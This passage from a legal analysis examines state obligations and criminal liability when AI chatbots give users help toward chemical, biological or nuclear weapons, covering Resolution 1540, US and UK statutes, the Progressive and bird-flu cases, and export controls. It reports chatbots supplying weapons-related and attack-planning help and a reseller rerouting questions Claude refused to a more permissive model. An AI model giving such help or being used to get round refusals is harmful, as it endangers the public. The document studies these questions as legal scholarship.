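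Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over "related materials", which include technology that could be used to design, make or use the weapons, if it is covered by treaties or multilateral arrangements or is on a national control list. Few if any of those lists include general-purpose chatbots, although some may cover technical information that a chatbot could give. States carry out this duty partly through export licensing, which was designed for goods and is poorly suited to conversations. Kim (2024) identifies three difficulties in applying these controls to AI: defining the controlled item, verifying the declared end use, and controlling more than the destination. Open-weight models present all three difficulties, because the same file can be used to write school essays or plan experiments, and anyone can download it anywhere.

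Paragraph 8 of the resolution only "calls upon" states to work with companies and inform them of their obligations, whereas paragraphs 1 to 3 contain binding decisions.

There is a decent argument that governments must require AI companies to install filters or watch for weapon makers. Article IV of the BWC requires states to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the development of biological weapons, and what is necessary changes with technology. The parties have agreed that Article I covers all relevant scientific developments, so it would be strange if the duty to prevent did not cover them too. The counterargument is that the texts leave the choice of measures to each state, and nobody has suggested that a state breaches Article IV by failing to censor libraries. Governments mostly present AI safeguards as good policy rather than a legal duty. The UAE Mission to the UN, for example,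 told the Security Council that it was essential for governments and technology companies to develop safeguards together, but it did not accuse anyone of a breach for lacking them.

A state probably must criminalise knowing help to weapon makers, but it probably has no specific duty yet to require filters on AI systems. This could change as evidence accumulates that AI systems help people make these weapons. The comparison between AI systems and libraries is already becoming less convincing, since a library does not answer follow-up questions or correct a reader's mistakes.

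### Due diligence

Due diligence is the legal term for the effort a state must make to stop private people from causing certain harms. A state is responsible if it failed to do what it reasonably could, not merely because the harm happened.

The classic case is the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, and Britain, despite warnings, did not stop one of them, the *Alabama*, from sailing. The arbitrators found that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence, though they did not treat the shipbuilders as its agents, and ordered it to pay the United States 15.5 million dollars.

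The Commission's articles contain no general rule on due diligence, so what it requires depends on the duty in question. Courts usually consider what the state knew or should have known, what means it had, and how serious the danger was. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent arises once a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it, but it is not required to succeed. Scholars have begun to apply the idea to AI. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2024), for example, is a chapter on due diligence obligations in the use of AI technologies.

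On these factors, the duty is greatest for the few countries where the leading AI companies are based. They can regulate the companies, and they have had warnings. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publicly acknowledged that users had asked for weapons-related help. A small country whose citizens only use the chatbots has far fewer means to act, and so less responsibility.

A state cannot act on a danger it doesn't know about, so a duty to prevent would seem to include some way of finding out. OpenAI did not report the accounts it closed over weapons questions, and US federal law did not require it to. No treaty specifies a reporting law, and few specialists would call the lack of one a breach in itself. But if an attack followed and the company's records showed that staff had noticed the attacker months before, the United States would find it much harder to argue that it had done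 what it reasonably could.

The duty to legislate is separate from due diligence. A state party to the CWC that has no law against private chemical weapons breaches Article VII even if nobody in the country has ever sought one.

### A conversation across three countries

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for help making a chemical weapon, and it gives him useful answers. He lives in one country, the company that makes the chatbot has its offices in a second, and the server that produced the answers is in a third. All three countries are parties to the CWC. The company's staff know nothing about him.

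No state has assisted him, because no state's conduct was involved. Each country is responsible only for its own duties, which differ.

**The user's country** has most of the responsibility. Its law must make his weapons project a crime, and its police are the ones who can find him. If he is a citizen of another country, that country must also extend its criminal law to what he does abroad.

The company's country must prohibit the company from helping anyone make these weapons, including a user on another continent. If the staff don't know what the user is doing, they have probably not committed an offence, and their government has not failed in its duty if it has the law and enforces it. The law on prevention is unsettled on whether the government must also require the company to look for such users.

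The country where the server is located must have a law that covers people and companies on its territory, including the firm that runs the data centre. In practice the country can do little, because the firm rents out computing power and normally does not read its customers' conversations, and the local police have no reason to ask for them.

Now suppose that the company's staff notice the man and tell their own police. Article VII also obliges the parties to cooperate and give each other legal assistance. If the police filed the report and told nobody, their country would have a weak defence, because it knew about the man and had an easy way to stop him.

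The result would also change if the company kept only its registration at home and moved its staff and servers abroad. Its home country would still have to be able to prosecute any staff who were its citizens. But the CWC's rule on conduct abroad covers only natural persons, so it does not oblige the home country to punish the company itself for what it does elsewhere. It is debatable whether a company with only a registered office in a country is "on" that country's territory. The country hosting the staff would have the clearest duty.

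If the man wanted a biological weapon, the company's country would have a narrower duty under the BWC, since Article IV covers making weapons on the country's own territory or under its jurisdiction or control. Its duty to prohibit the company's assistance would come mainly from Resolution 1540.

If he worked in his own government's secret weapons programme, that government would be breaking the CWC. The company's country would still have to prohibit the company from helping, because the CWC's ban on assisting "anyone" covers help to a state. Resolution 1540 is a weaker basis for this duty, since the Security Council wrote it with terrorists in mind.

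Resellers can bring in a fourth country, as might have happened with the platform that took the questions Claude refused and sent them to a more permissive model. Customers then mostly respond to a strict law in one country by going to a company in another, unless that country has a similar law and enforces it.

### How far states have carried out Resolution 1540

British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a statement to the Security Council, called the resolution the only universal, legally binding instrument that obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. Enforcement is weak, however, because the committee of Council members that monitors the resolution, with help from a group of experts, cannot inspect states or punish them.

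According to UN Press' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, 185 UN members had sent the committee a first report on their measures by August 2025, and eight had not. The number was still 185 the following March. The figure doesn't show how many states have passed laws, and some of the reports are old; Liberia last submitted one in 2013. Only 48 states had submitted plans for carrying out the resolution's main provisions, and 24 had asked for help.

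UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN office that supports the committee, reports that six of the eleven members of the Southeast Asian association ASEAN have enacted export control legislation, 22 years after the resolution. A country without these paragraph 3 trade controls may still have the criminal law that paragraph 2 requires, but the figure suggests that many governments are a long way from controlling intangible technology.

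AI has come up in speeches and workshops related to the committee's work. Algeria's delegate told the Council in August 2025 that AI had intensified the threat. In September 2025 British universities and UNODA started 1540 TechHorizon, a project to study how new technologies affect the resolution, and its June 2026 symposium discussed AI and intangible transfers. UNODA has also proposed an AI tool to help national officials identify controlled goods. Neither UNODA's newsletter nor the UN's account of the Council debate mentions a state that has applied its Resolution 1540 laws to an AI company or an AI system.

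The committee is not well placed to press the matter. What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by analysts who follow the Security Council, reported in March 2026 that the committee had no chair because Council members were still negotiating who would chair each committee. Three of its nine expert posts were vacant. In 2025 its members failed to agree on any of six drafts of a work programme. They adopted the 2026 programme after a single draft. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who worked on it, says the draft deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement.

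New technology is one of those subjects. Russia told the Council in August 2025 that members should not artificially add topics such as digital development and information security to the committee's work. Russia wants the experts to act only under the committee's strict direction, while the United States wants them to have more freedom. American diplomats complained that Russia had kept the experts away from events on sensitive topics, including the development of synthetic pathogens.

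The next chance to address AI under the resolution is a comprehensive review due by December 2027. The committee has begun updating each country's "matrix", a standard table of the measures the country has taken. In 2025, South Korea suggested that the committee consider whether the template, last revised in 2017, still suits the technology. A new entry on whether a country's laws cover help given through AI systems would take little work and would produce the first official record of which countries' laws do. Under the committee's usual practice, a single member's objection could block the entry.

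## When is a user or an AI company criminally liable?

Many countries criminalise preparing a weapon of mass destruction as well as using one. A user who sets out to make one with an AI system's help may therefore be guilty long before hurting anyone. Convicting the company is much harder, because nearly every relevant offence requires someone at the company to know about or want what the user is doing, and usually nobody does.

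### The user

In the United States, section 175 of the federal criminal code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), applies to anyone who knowingly develops, makes, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon". The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, including for attempts. A lesser offence covers possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, so a prosecutor can convict someone without proving a plan to attack.

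Section 229, in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter, applies the same approach. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Bond v. United States* (2014). A woman had spread chemicals on things her husband's lover would touch, causing a minor burn. The Court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. A user who asked a chatbot about poison because of a private grudge would more likely face a state charge of attempted murder than a federal weapons charge.

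The nuclear offences mostly concern materials. Section 831, in the U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022), covers possessing nuclear material without authority in circumstances likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Making a warhead is a separate crime under the Atomic Energy Act. Section 832 punishes support for the weapons programme of a terrorist organisation, or of a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. It also bans private people from developing radiological weapons. Section 2332h, on *Radiological dispersal devices*, carries a sentence of at least 25 years, even for a failed attempt.

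American courts convict people for possessing ricin even when they have not attacked anyone. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists a man sentenced to three and a half years after his ricin was found in a Las Vegas hotel room in 2008, and another sentenced to six years after keeping ricin in a coffee can for about ten years. In October 2026 a federal grand jury indicted an Ohio man for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). None of these possession offences depends on where the defendant learned about the poison, so learning about it from a chatbot would not be a defence or an additional crime.

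The law is less clear on when a user who has only asked questions commits a crime. An attempt requires intent and what American courts call a "substantial step". A general question about nerve agents is not a substantial step. Ordering materials from a chatbot's shopping list very probably is, if the user means to make a weapon. It is harder to say whether a user who has a detailed plan but has bought nothing has taken a substantial step.

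Whether a plotter's helper is a human or an AI matters for two other offences. A conspiracy needs an agreement between at least two people, and solicitation means urging another person to commit a crime. A chatbot is not a person, so someone who plots alone with one commits neither offence. If the plotter had recruited a human chemist instead, they could both have been guilty of conspiracy soon after they agreed.

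British law begins with similar bans. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans developing or acquiring an agent of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, which is the general-purpose criterion from the Biological Weapons Convention. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 bans developing, producing or possessing chemical weapons. The maximum sentence under both Acts is life imprisonment.

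But in Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, and since 2019 to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew what kind of information it was, but they need not show any terrorist purpose. The defendant can plead a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. In 2009, the House of Lords held that a prisoner who said he had gathered bomb-making information to annoy his guards did not have a reasonable excuse.

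A chatbot's tailored instructions for making a weapon would easily fall under section 58. A user in Manchester could therefore commit a serious crime by asking for and reading them, while a user in Ohio who did only that would probably commit no crime.

### The supplier of information

Section 842(p) of the US criminal code punishes teaching people to make weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces the law to the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Within hours of the attack, instructions for a similar bomb appeared on the internet. Congress took four years to pass the law, partly because of concerns about free speech. In 1997 the Justice Department told Congress that anyone could easily find instructions for bombs and even weapons of mass destruction, and that existing law did not cover some of the people who spread them.

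Section 842(p) makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using such a weapon, intending that somebody will use the information for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to someone "knowing that such person intends" to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and an organisation can be fined $500,000.

The words "any person" in this statute include companies, and the statute covers distribution over the internet. A chatbot's answer could therefore qualify as information that the company distributed. The chatbot cannot commit the offence, so a prosecutor would have to show that a human had the necessary intent or knowledge. American courts generally attribute an employee's knowledge to the company if the employee was doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit.

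That test is hard to meet for a service with so many users. Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion requests a day. Staff read almost none of them. Employees usually see a conversation flagged by a filter only after the chatbot has answered, and learning of a plan later does not make the earlier answer a crime. Knowing that some users want weapons is not enough either. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court refused to treat social media companies as accomplices to an Islamic State attack just because they knew that the group used their services.

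Another problem with section 842(p) is that it relies on the term "crime of violence". The usual federal definition had two parts, and in 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the broader one as too vague. The remaining part requires force, or an attempt or threat to use it, as an element of the crime. Secretly making or keeping a toxin may not meet that definition, so prosecutors might have to prove that the recipient planned to use the toxin on somebody.

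### What would change the company's position

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1940s show how an ordinary supplier can become a criminal. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court cleared people who had sold sugar and yeast that ended up in illegal distilleries, because selling goods that buyers misused did not make the sellers part of the conspiracy. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold morphine to a small-town doctor in quantities no legitimate practice could have used. The company had kept selling after the government warned it that unlawful dealers were among its buyers.

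Suppose a safety team reads an account's conversations and reports to a manager that the user is trying to make a toxin and has named a target. The manager leaves the account open because the customer pays well, and the chatbot keeps giving useful answers. The manager knows what this user intends, and the law attributes that knowledge to the company. This looks much more like the morphine case than the sugar case.

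A company could not safely protect itself by telling staff never to open the alerts. American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge if a person believes that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. But ordinary carelessness, such as a backlog of unread alerts, does not meet that test.

General warnings also do not give a company the knowledge that section 842(p) requires. Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reported on 3 December that a coalition of state and local prosecutors had urged AI companies to expand their safeguards. An appeal like that would not meet the requirement because it identifies no user, though it might help someone suing the company for negligence.

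A company that closes a user's account stops supplying information, and if it then tells nobody, as OpenAI did, it probably commits no federal crime. In a similar case in CNN's timeline, the cousin of the man with ricin in Las Vegas received two years' probation for knowing about the poison. But the federal offence of hiding a felony requires a crime that has already happened and, as courts interpret it, some act of concealment. A person who has only asked a chatbot about ricin may not have committed a felony for the company to hide.

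Other American laws may suit prosecutors better than section 842(p).

- **Assisting with a chemical weapon.** Section 229 also covers anyone who knowingly helps another person make one "in any way". Section 175 mentions only help to a foreign state or an organisation, so a prosecutor would have to treat somebody who helped a lone individual make a biological weapon as an accomplice under the general law.
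- **Material support for a listed crime.** Section 2339A of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* covers "expert advice or assistance" that the giver knows or intends will go towards crimes that include violations of sections 175, 229 and 831. It does not ask whether the crime is violent. Doyle (2023), in *Terrorist Material Support*, counts the material support laws among the most frequently prosecuted federal anti-terrorism statutes.
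- **Material support for a terrorist organisation.** Under section 2339B the giver must know that the organisation is on the US government's list or engages in terrorism, but need not know what the help is for. An employee who knowingly kept an Islamic State account running could be guilty even if the group used the chatbot only to write leaflets.

Britain's Serious Crime Act 2007 contains a comparable offence of assisting a crime while believing that somebody will commit it.

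The publisher of an open-weight model is even less likely to be liable, because it usually knows nothing about any particular recipient and cannot see what people ask once they run the model on their own computers. But the intent version of section 842(p) does not require a particular recipient. A person who stripped the safeguards from a model, trained it on weapons literature and offered it to an extremist forum for use in attacks could be guilty without knowing who the forum's members were. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that model parameters are "information pertaining to" making a weapon, a question no court has decided.

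### War crimes

If somebody uses the weapon in a war, international criminal law may apply to them and to those who helped. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use poison or "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". These crimes originally applied only to wars between states, but the Court's members agreed to extend them to civil wars in 2010 and to add biological weapons in 2017. Each amendment binds only the members that ratify it, and only a small minority have ratified the one on biological weapons. The United States, Russia, China and India are not members of the Court.

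The Statute does not mention nuclear weapons. At the 1998 negotiations, several states objected to a text that would name chemical and biological weapons but leave out the great powers' nuclear weapons. The negotiators dropped the references to all three and kept the older wording about poison and gas. The Court could still try someone for a nuclear strike as an attack on civilians, if it had jurisdiction. It could not try anyone for merely making a chemical weapon, because the war crime is using one, though it can punish attempted use.

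An AI company's staff are more likely to be charged with aiding a crime than with using a weapon. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Other international tribunals have required only that the helper knew the assistance would contribute to the crime. The Special Court for Sierra Leone applied that standard in 2013 when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia.

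The difference matters most for suppliers, whose motive is usually profit. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch to death after finding that his firm had supplied the SS with poison gas and that he knew the SS was using it to kill prisoners. His deputy received the same sentence, but the court acquitted a technician who had no influence over the sales. Dutch courts later imprisoned Frans van Anraat, a businessman who had sold Iraq the ingredients for mustard gas in the 1980s. On a strict reading of "purpose", both Tesch and van Anraat might have escaped conviction, because they could profit whether or not the gas killed anyone.

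Lawyers disagree about how strictly to read the word "purpose" in Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, which covers people who assist a crime. Article 25(3)(d) separately covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing that the group intends to commit it. An engineer who kept tuning a model for an army unit, knowing that the unit was about to use sarin, would be at serious risk of liability under that provision, whatever the engineer's motive. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so the company itself could be prosecuted only in national courts.

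The table applies the main offences to the people and companies involved.

| Offence | State of mind required | User | Company employee | Company | Open-weight publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making or acquiring a biological or chemical weapon (US sections 175 and 229) | Knowledge, with no peaceful purpose | Yes | Only as a knowing helper | Only through such an employee | Very unlikely |
| Distributing weapons information (US section 842(p)) | Intent that it serve a violent crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one | Only by passing it on | Yes, after learning of a user's plan | Only through such an employee | Only if it wants misuse or knows a recipient's plan |
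| Material support (US section 2339A) | Knowledge or intent that the help will serve a listed crime | Only by helping others | Yes, after learning of a user's plan | Only through such an employee | Very unlikely |
| Collecting information useful to terrorists (UK section 58) | Knowledge of what the information is, and no reasonable excuse | Yes | Unlikely, since safety work is probably an excuse | Unlikely | Unlikely |
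| Aiding a war crime (Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(c)) | Purpose of facilitating the crime | Yes, if helping those who use the weapon | Rarely | No | Rarely, and only as an individual |

### Cases in which AI played a part

No known prosecution has been based on AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The closest is the ricin case in India, but the reported charges do not mention AI.

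The closest American example involved a bomb, which federal law also classes as a weapon of mass destruction. In May 2025 a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber and injuring four people. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) describes chat records that, according to the authorities, showed the bomber researching explosives. Prosecutors charged a second man with providing material support by supplying chemicals. The charge was based on the chemicals, and the chat records were evidence of the bomber's plans. The second man died in custody weeks later, so no court ruled on the case.

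Prosecutors have also used chat records in cases of ordinary violence. *OpenAI faces criminal investigation after murder suspect asked ChatGPT* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Florida prosecutors cited a murder defendant's questions to ChatGPT about disposing of a body. Such records do not guarantee a conviction. A North Carolina woman was charged with attempted murder in 2025 after her husband accused her of trying to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that the husband has since sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped her plan the poisoning.

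The only prominent criminal investigation of an AI company concerns a shooting. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating whether OpenAI was criminally responsible for an attack at Florida State University that killed two people. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had advised the suspect on weapons, timing and location, and that a person who did the same would face a murder charge. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available across the internet and had not encouraged the crime. The state demanded the company's internal policies and training materials. Uthmeier wanted to find out "who knew what, designed what or should have known what" (Gold, 2026, *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*).

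Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026) explains that Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal. Florida courts also require the helper to intend the crime, and Uthmeier's comparison with a human adviser leaves out that requirement. "Should have known" is a test for negligence, and a jury could find that OpenAI's staff met it without finding that any of them wanted a shooting. OpenAI's point that the information was public is weaker than it looks, since Congress passed section 842(p) after hearing that such information was already widely available. The company's better defence is that nobody there knew about the suspect's plan.

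The state's civil case has moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, and News Service of Florida's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) reported a further filing in that suit in late September. Earlier that month, Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). The proposal suggests he may not be confident that existing law covers OpenAI.

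## Can the law restrict weapons information itself?

The law can restrict weapons information, and the United States has done so since 1946. But in the best-known disputes, the restrictions only delayed publication by some months. They worked while only a few people held the information and served no purpose once somebody published it. AI makes restriction harder because a model can piece together information that nobody has published.

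### Restricted Data and the hydrogen bomb

American law treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it exists, whereas other information usually becomes secret when an official classifies it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress designed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to continue the strict secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. The 1954 Act that replaced it defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in this category until the government removes it.

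The definition does not depend on who worked out the data, or how. Lawyers call such information "born classified". In *‘Born Classified’*, a newspaper column on the first major test of the idea, Goodale (1979) explained that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

That test concerned Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had used unclassified sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. In February 1979 the magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that parts of the draft were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

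In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts of its article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb requires a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he worried that it could help a medium-sized country move faster and avoid dead ends. In the terms of the AI debate, he found little uplift for a novice but some for a state. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which could not be undone.

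The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the information, and in June 1979 it offered better evidence. The government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. Both sides agreed that one report contained everything the government called the essential secret. Warren's ruling that month in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* nevertheless kept the order in force, holding that an official error had not moved the reports into "the public domain". He could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. This reasoning is awkward for AI companies, since a model may have learned from a document that the government published by mistake and later withdrew.

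The order lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that set out much the same ideas as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. The encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive* concludes that the government "ultimately lost the legal war". But no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning, and the provisions he applied remain law.

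It is hard to say how much the secrecy had achieved before 1979. Warren thought it significant that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one. The cost and difficulty of building the industry needed to make one, which he also stressed, would explain that just as well.

If a chatbot inferred an undisclosed feature of a warhead from published physics, its answer would immediately meet the definition of Restricted Data, even if no official ever saw it. But the company would break the law by disclosing it only if it had "reason to believe" that somebody would use the data to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. A company that had never seen the answer would probably have no such reason. One that had received a warning from the Department of Energy would be in a weaker position, as *The Progressive* was.

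The Act covers only nuclear information, and the United States has no equivalent law for chemical or biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle in 1979, told Warren that recombinant DNA research might one day produce a similar conflict, and one arose in 2011.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done similar work. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily between humans. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, so two laboratories, two journals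 and their reviewers had the full details.

American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the drafts. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals leave out key details and share them only with researchers who needed them. The journals agreed, and 39 flu researchers paused this kind of work.

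In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of one revised paper and 12 to 6 to recommend it for the other. Members had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. The plan to share details selectively had also failed. In *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012), board member Ken Berns said that there was no good international way to get the details to people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job. An AI company that wants to give vaccine researchers fuller answers than it gives the public has to solve the same problem.

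The Dutch government did have a legal power, export licensing, though it was not designed for scientific papers. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, recounts that officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available. European Union rules listed the virus and related technology, and the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU required a licence. Submitting the final manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, therefore counted as an export.

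Fouchier at first vowed never to apply for a licence to publish a scientific manuscript, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He might have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without one, as Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes, and he eventually applied under protest. Henk Bleker, the responsible junior minister, granted the licence on 27 April 2012. His letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Bleker, 2012), cites the favourable advice of the American board, which had no legal authority in the United States.

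Erasmus went to court anyway, to establish that scientists do not need export licences to publish. It relied on exemptions for basic research and for information in the public domain, and Fouchier argued that his methods were well known. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the court rejected both arguments. The court held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", that judges should read the exemptions strictly, and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their research is basic.

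In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment without deciding whether it was right. The court said Erasmus had no legal interest in the case because it had received its licence. The Dutch government took the ruling as support for its approach, while van der Bruggen thought it left the legal basis for such licences unclear. He said that scientists and their lawyers still assumed a licence was needed.

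By then, both papers had been in print for three years. The controls had delayed them by some months and may have led to more careful wording, but they kept nothing secret permanently. They also applied only to pathogens on a list. Fouchier observed in 2013 that H7N9, another bird flu virus that had begun killing people in China, was not on the EU's list, so the ruling did not affect his research on it.

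Since then, American policy has concentrated on the funding stage, before there is a manuscript to suppress. From March 2012, government agencies had to review research proposals involving certain dangerous pathogens before funding them. Epstein notes that these policies cover only government-funded research, and that extending them to private research would take new regulations or a new law. This limit matters for AI because most AI developers are private companies.

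### How export control treats knowledge

Export controls began with goods but now cover knowledge too. A government publishes a list of sensitive items, and anyone who wants to send one abroad needs a licence. The list also covers technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Specialists call it an intangible transfer when an exporter sends technology by email, file transfer or telephone, or explains it in conversation.

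If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, American law treats this as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". The company may therefore need a licence before one of its foreign engineers can open a file containing such technology, unless the engineer is a permanent resident. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) reproduces an older version of the rule, which counted inspecting equipment and talking about it as ways of releasing technology.

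For chemical and biological weapons, most export control lists follow those of the Australia Group, an informal body of supplier countries. It began in 1985, after a UN investigation found that Iraq had obtained chemicals and equipment for its chemical weapons from several Western states. The Australia Group (2026) now has 42 member countries plus the European Union. Its lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment are public, and many non-members copy them. The lists are not legally binding, and each government decides which licences to grant. At the group's June 2026 meeting, members discussed intangible transfers and the benefits and risks of AI, but the chair's statement announced no controls on AI models.

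The EU's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) covers software and technology as well as goods, and because lists go out of date, it also has a catch-all clause for unlisted items. If the authorities tell an exporter that an unlisted item may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the exporter needs a licence. The clause does not mention radiological weapons. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The clause is the closest export law comes to the general-purpose criterion, because it depends on the item's intended use.

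The current American rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, exempts unclassified technology from export control once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This covers library books, talks at open conferences and pages on public websites. It also covers manuscripts that authors send to foreign editors for publication, so an American researcher in Fouchier's position would not have needed a licence.

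A second American exemption covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish (Bureau of Industry and Security, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*). Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, warns its staff that they lose this exemption if they accept limits on publication or on which nationalities may join the project. The EU's control list, as EU Monitor reproduces it, exempts public information and "basic scientific research" from its nuclear technology controls, and a similar note applies to most other technology.

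These exemptions stop export law from interfering with ordinary science, but they also mean that disclosing technology to the whole world often needs no licence. A company that emails controlled technology to one laboratory abroad may commit an offence, but the American rules may no longer apply if it posts the same technology on a public website.

American law closes part of this gap by regulating people as well as items. Under a separate rule, Americans need a licence to knowingly support the making of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, even if their services use only public information. An American engineer who helped a foreign weapons laboratory with textbook chemistry could break this rule.

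### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Suppose a user in another country asks an American company's chatbot how to make an item on the control list. If the chatbot repeats what is in a published textbook, the answer is not subject to export control, because the technology is already public.

The harder case is an answer that draws only on public sources but has not itself been published. The American exemption depends on whether the technology itself, rather than the information it was derived from, has been made available to the public. On that reading, a new and specific method that a model derives from published papers is unpublished technology, and sending it abroad is an export. The Dutch court took a similar view when it refused to let Fouchier rely on the fact that his methods were well known.

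A company might argue that its chatbot is exempt as a publication, but the argument is weak. The American rule exempts information available by subscription to anyone who wants to buy it, whereas a private answer to one user is not available to other subscribers, and companies such as Anthropic exclude users in some countries. A better defence is that control lists cover only technology that is specifically necessary for a listed item. General explanations of how proteins fold or how chemists purify a product would rarely be covered, even if the model phrased them in a new way.

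A chatbot's answer can probably be an export, but only if it is new and specific. No court has tested this. A company cannot apply for a licence for an answer that does not exist until the user asks the question, so it would have to refuse the whole category of questions or identify the user first. The Commerce Department can also impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules, so a company might in theory be liable for an answer that none of its staff had read.

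An exporter's knowledge matters more under the EU's catch-all control. A European company that learned a customer abroad wanted help with a biological weapon would have to notify the authorities before supplying software or technology for it, even if the software or technology was not on a control list.

### Harmless facts in combination

Chatbots are especially good at collecting scattered facts and arranging them for a purpose. A user might ask ten questions whose answers are all in a university library and end up with a plan that isn't in any library. This is the problem of aggregation, in which facts that are harmless separately become sensitive when combined.

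Under American classification rules, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. But ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not cover a private company's chatbot.

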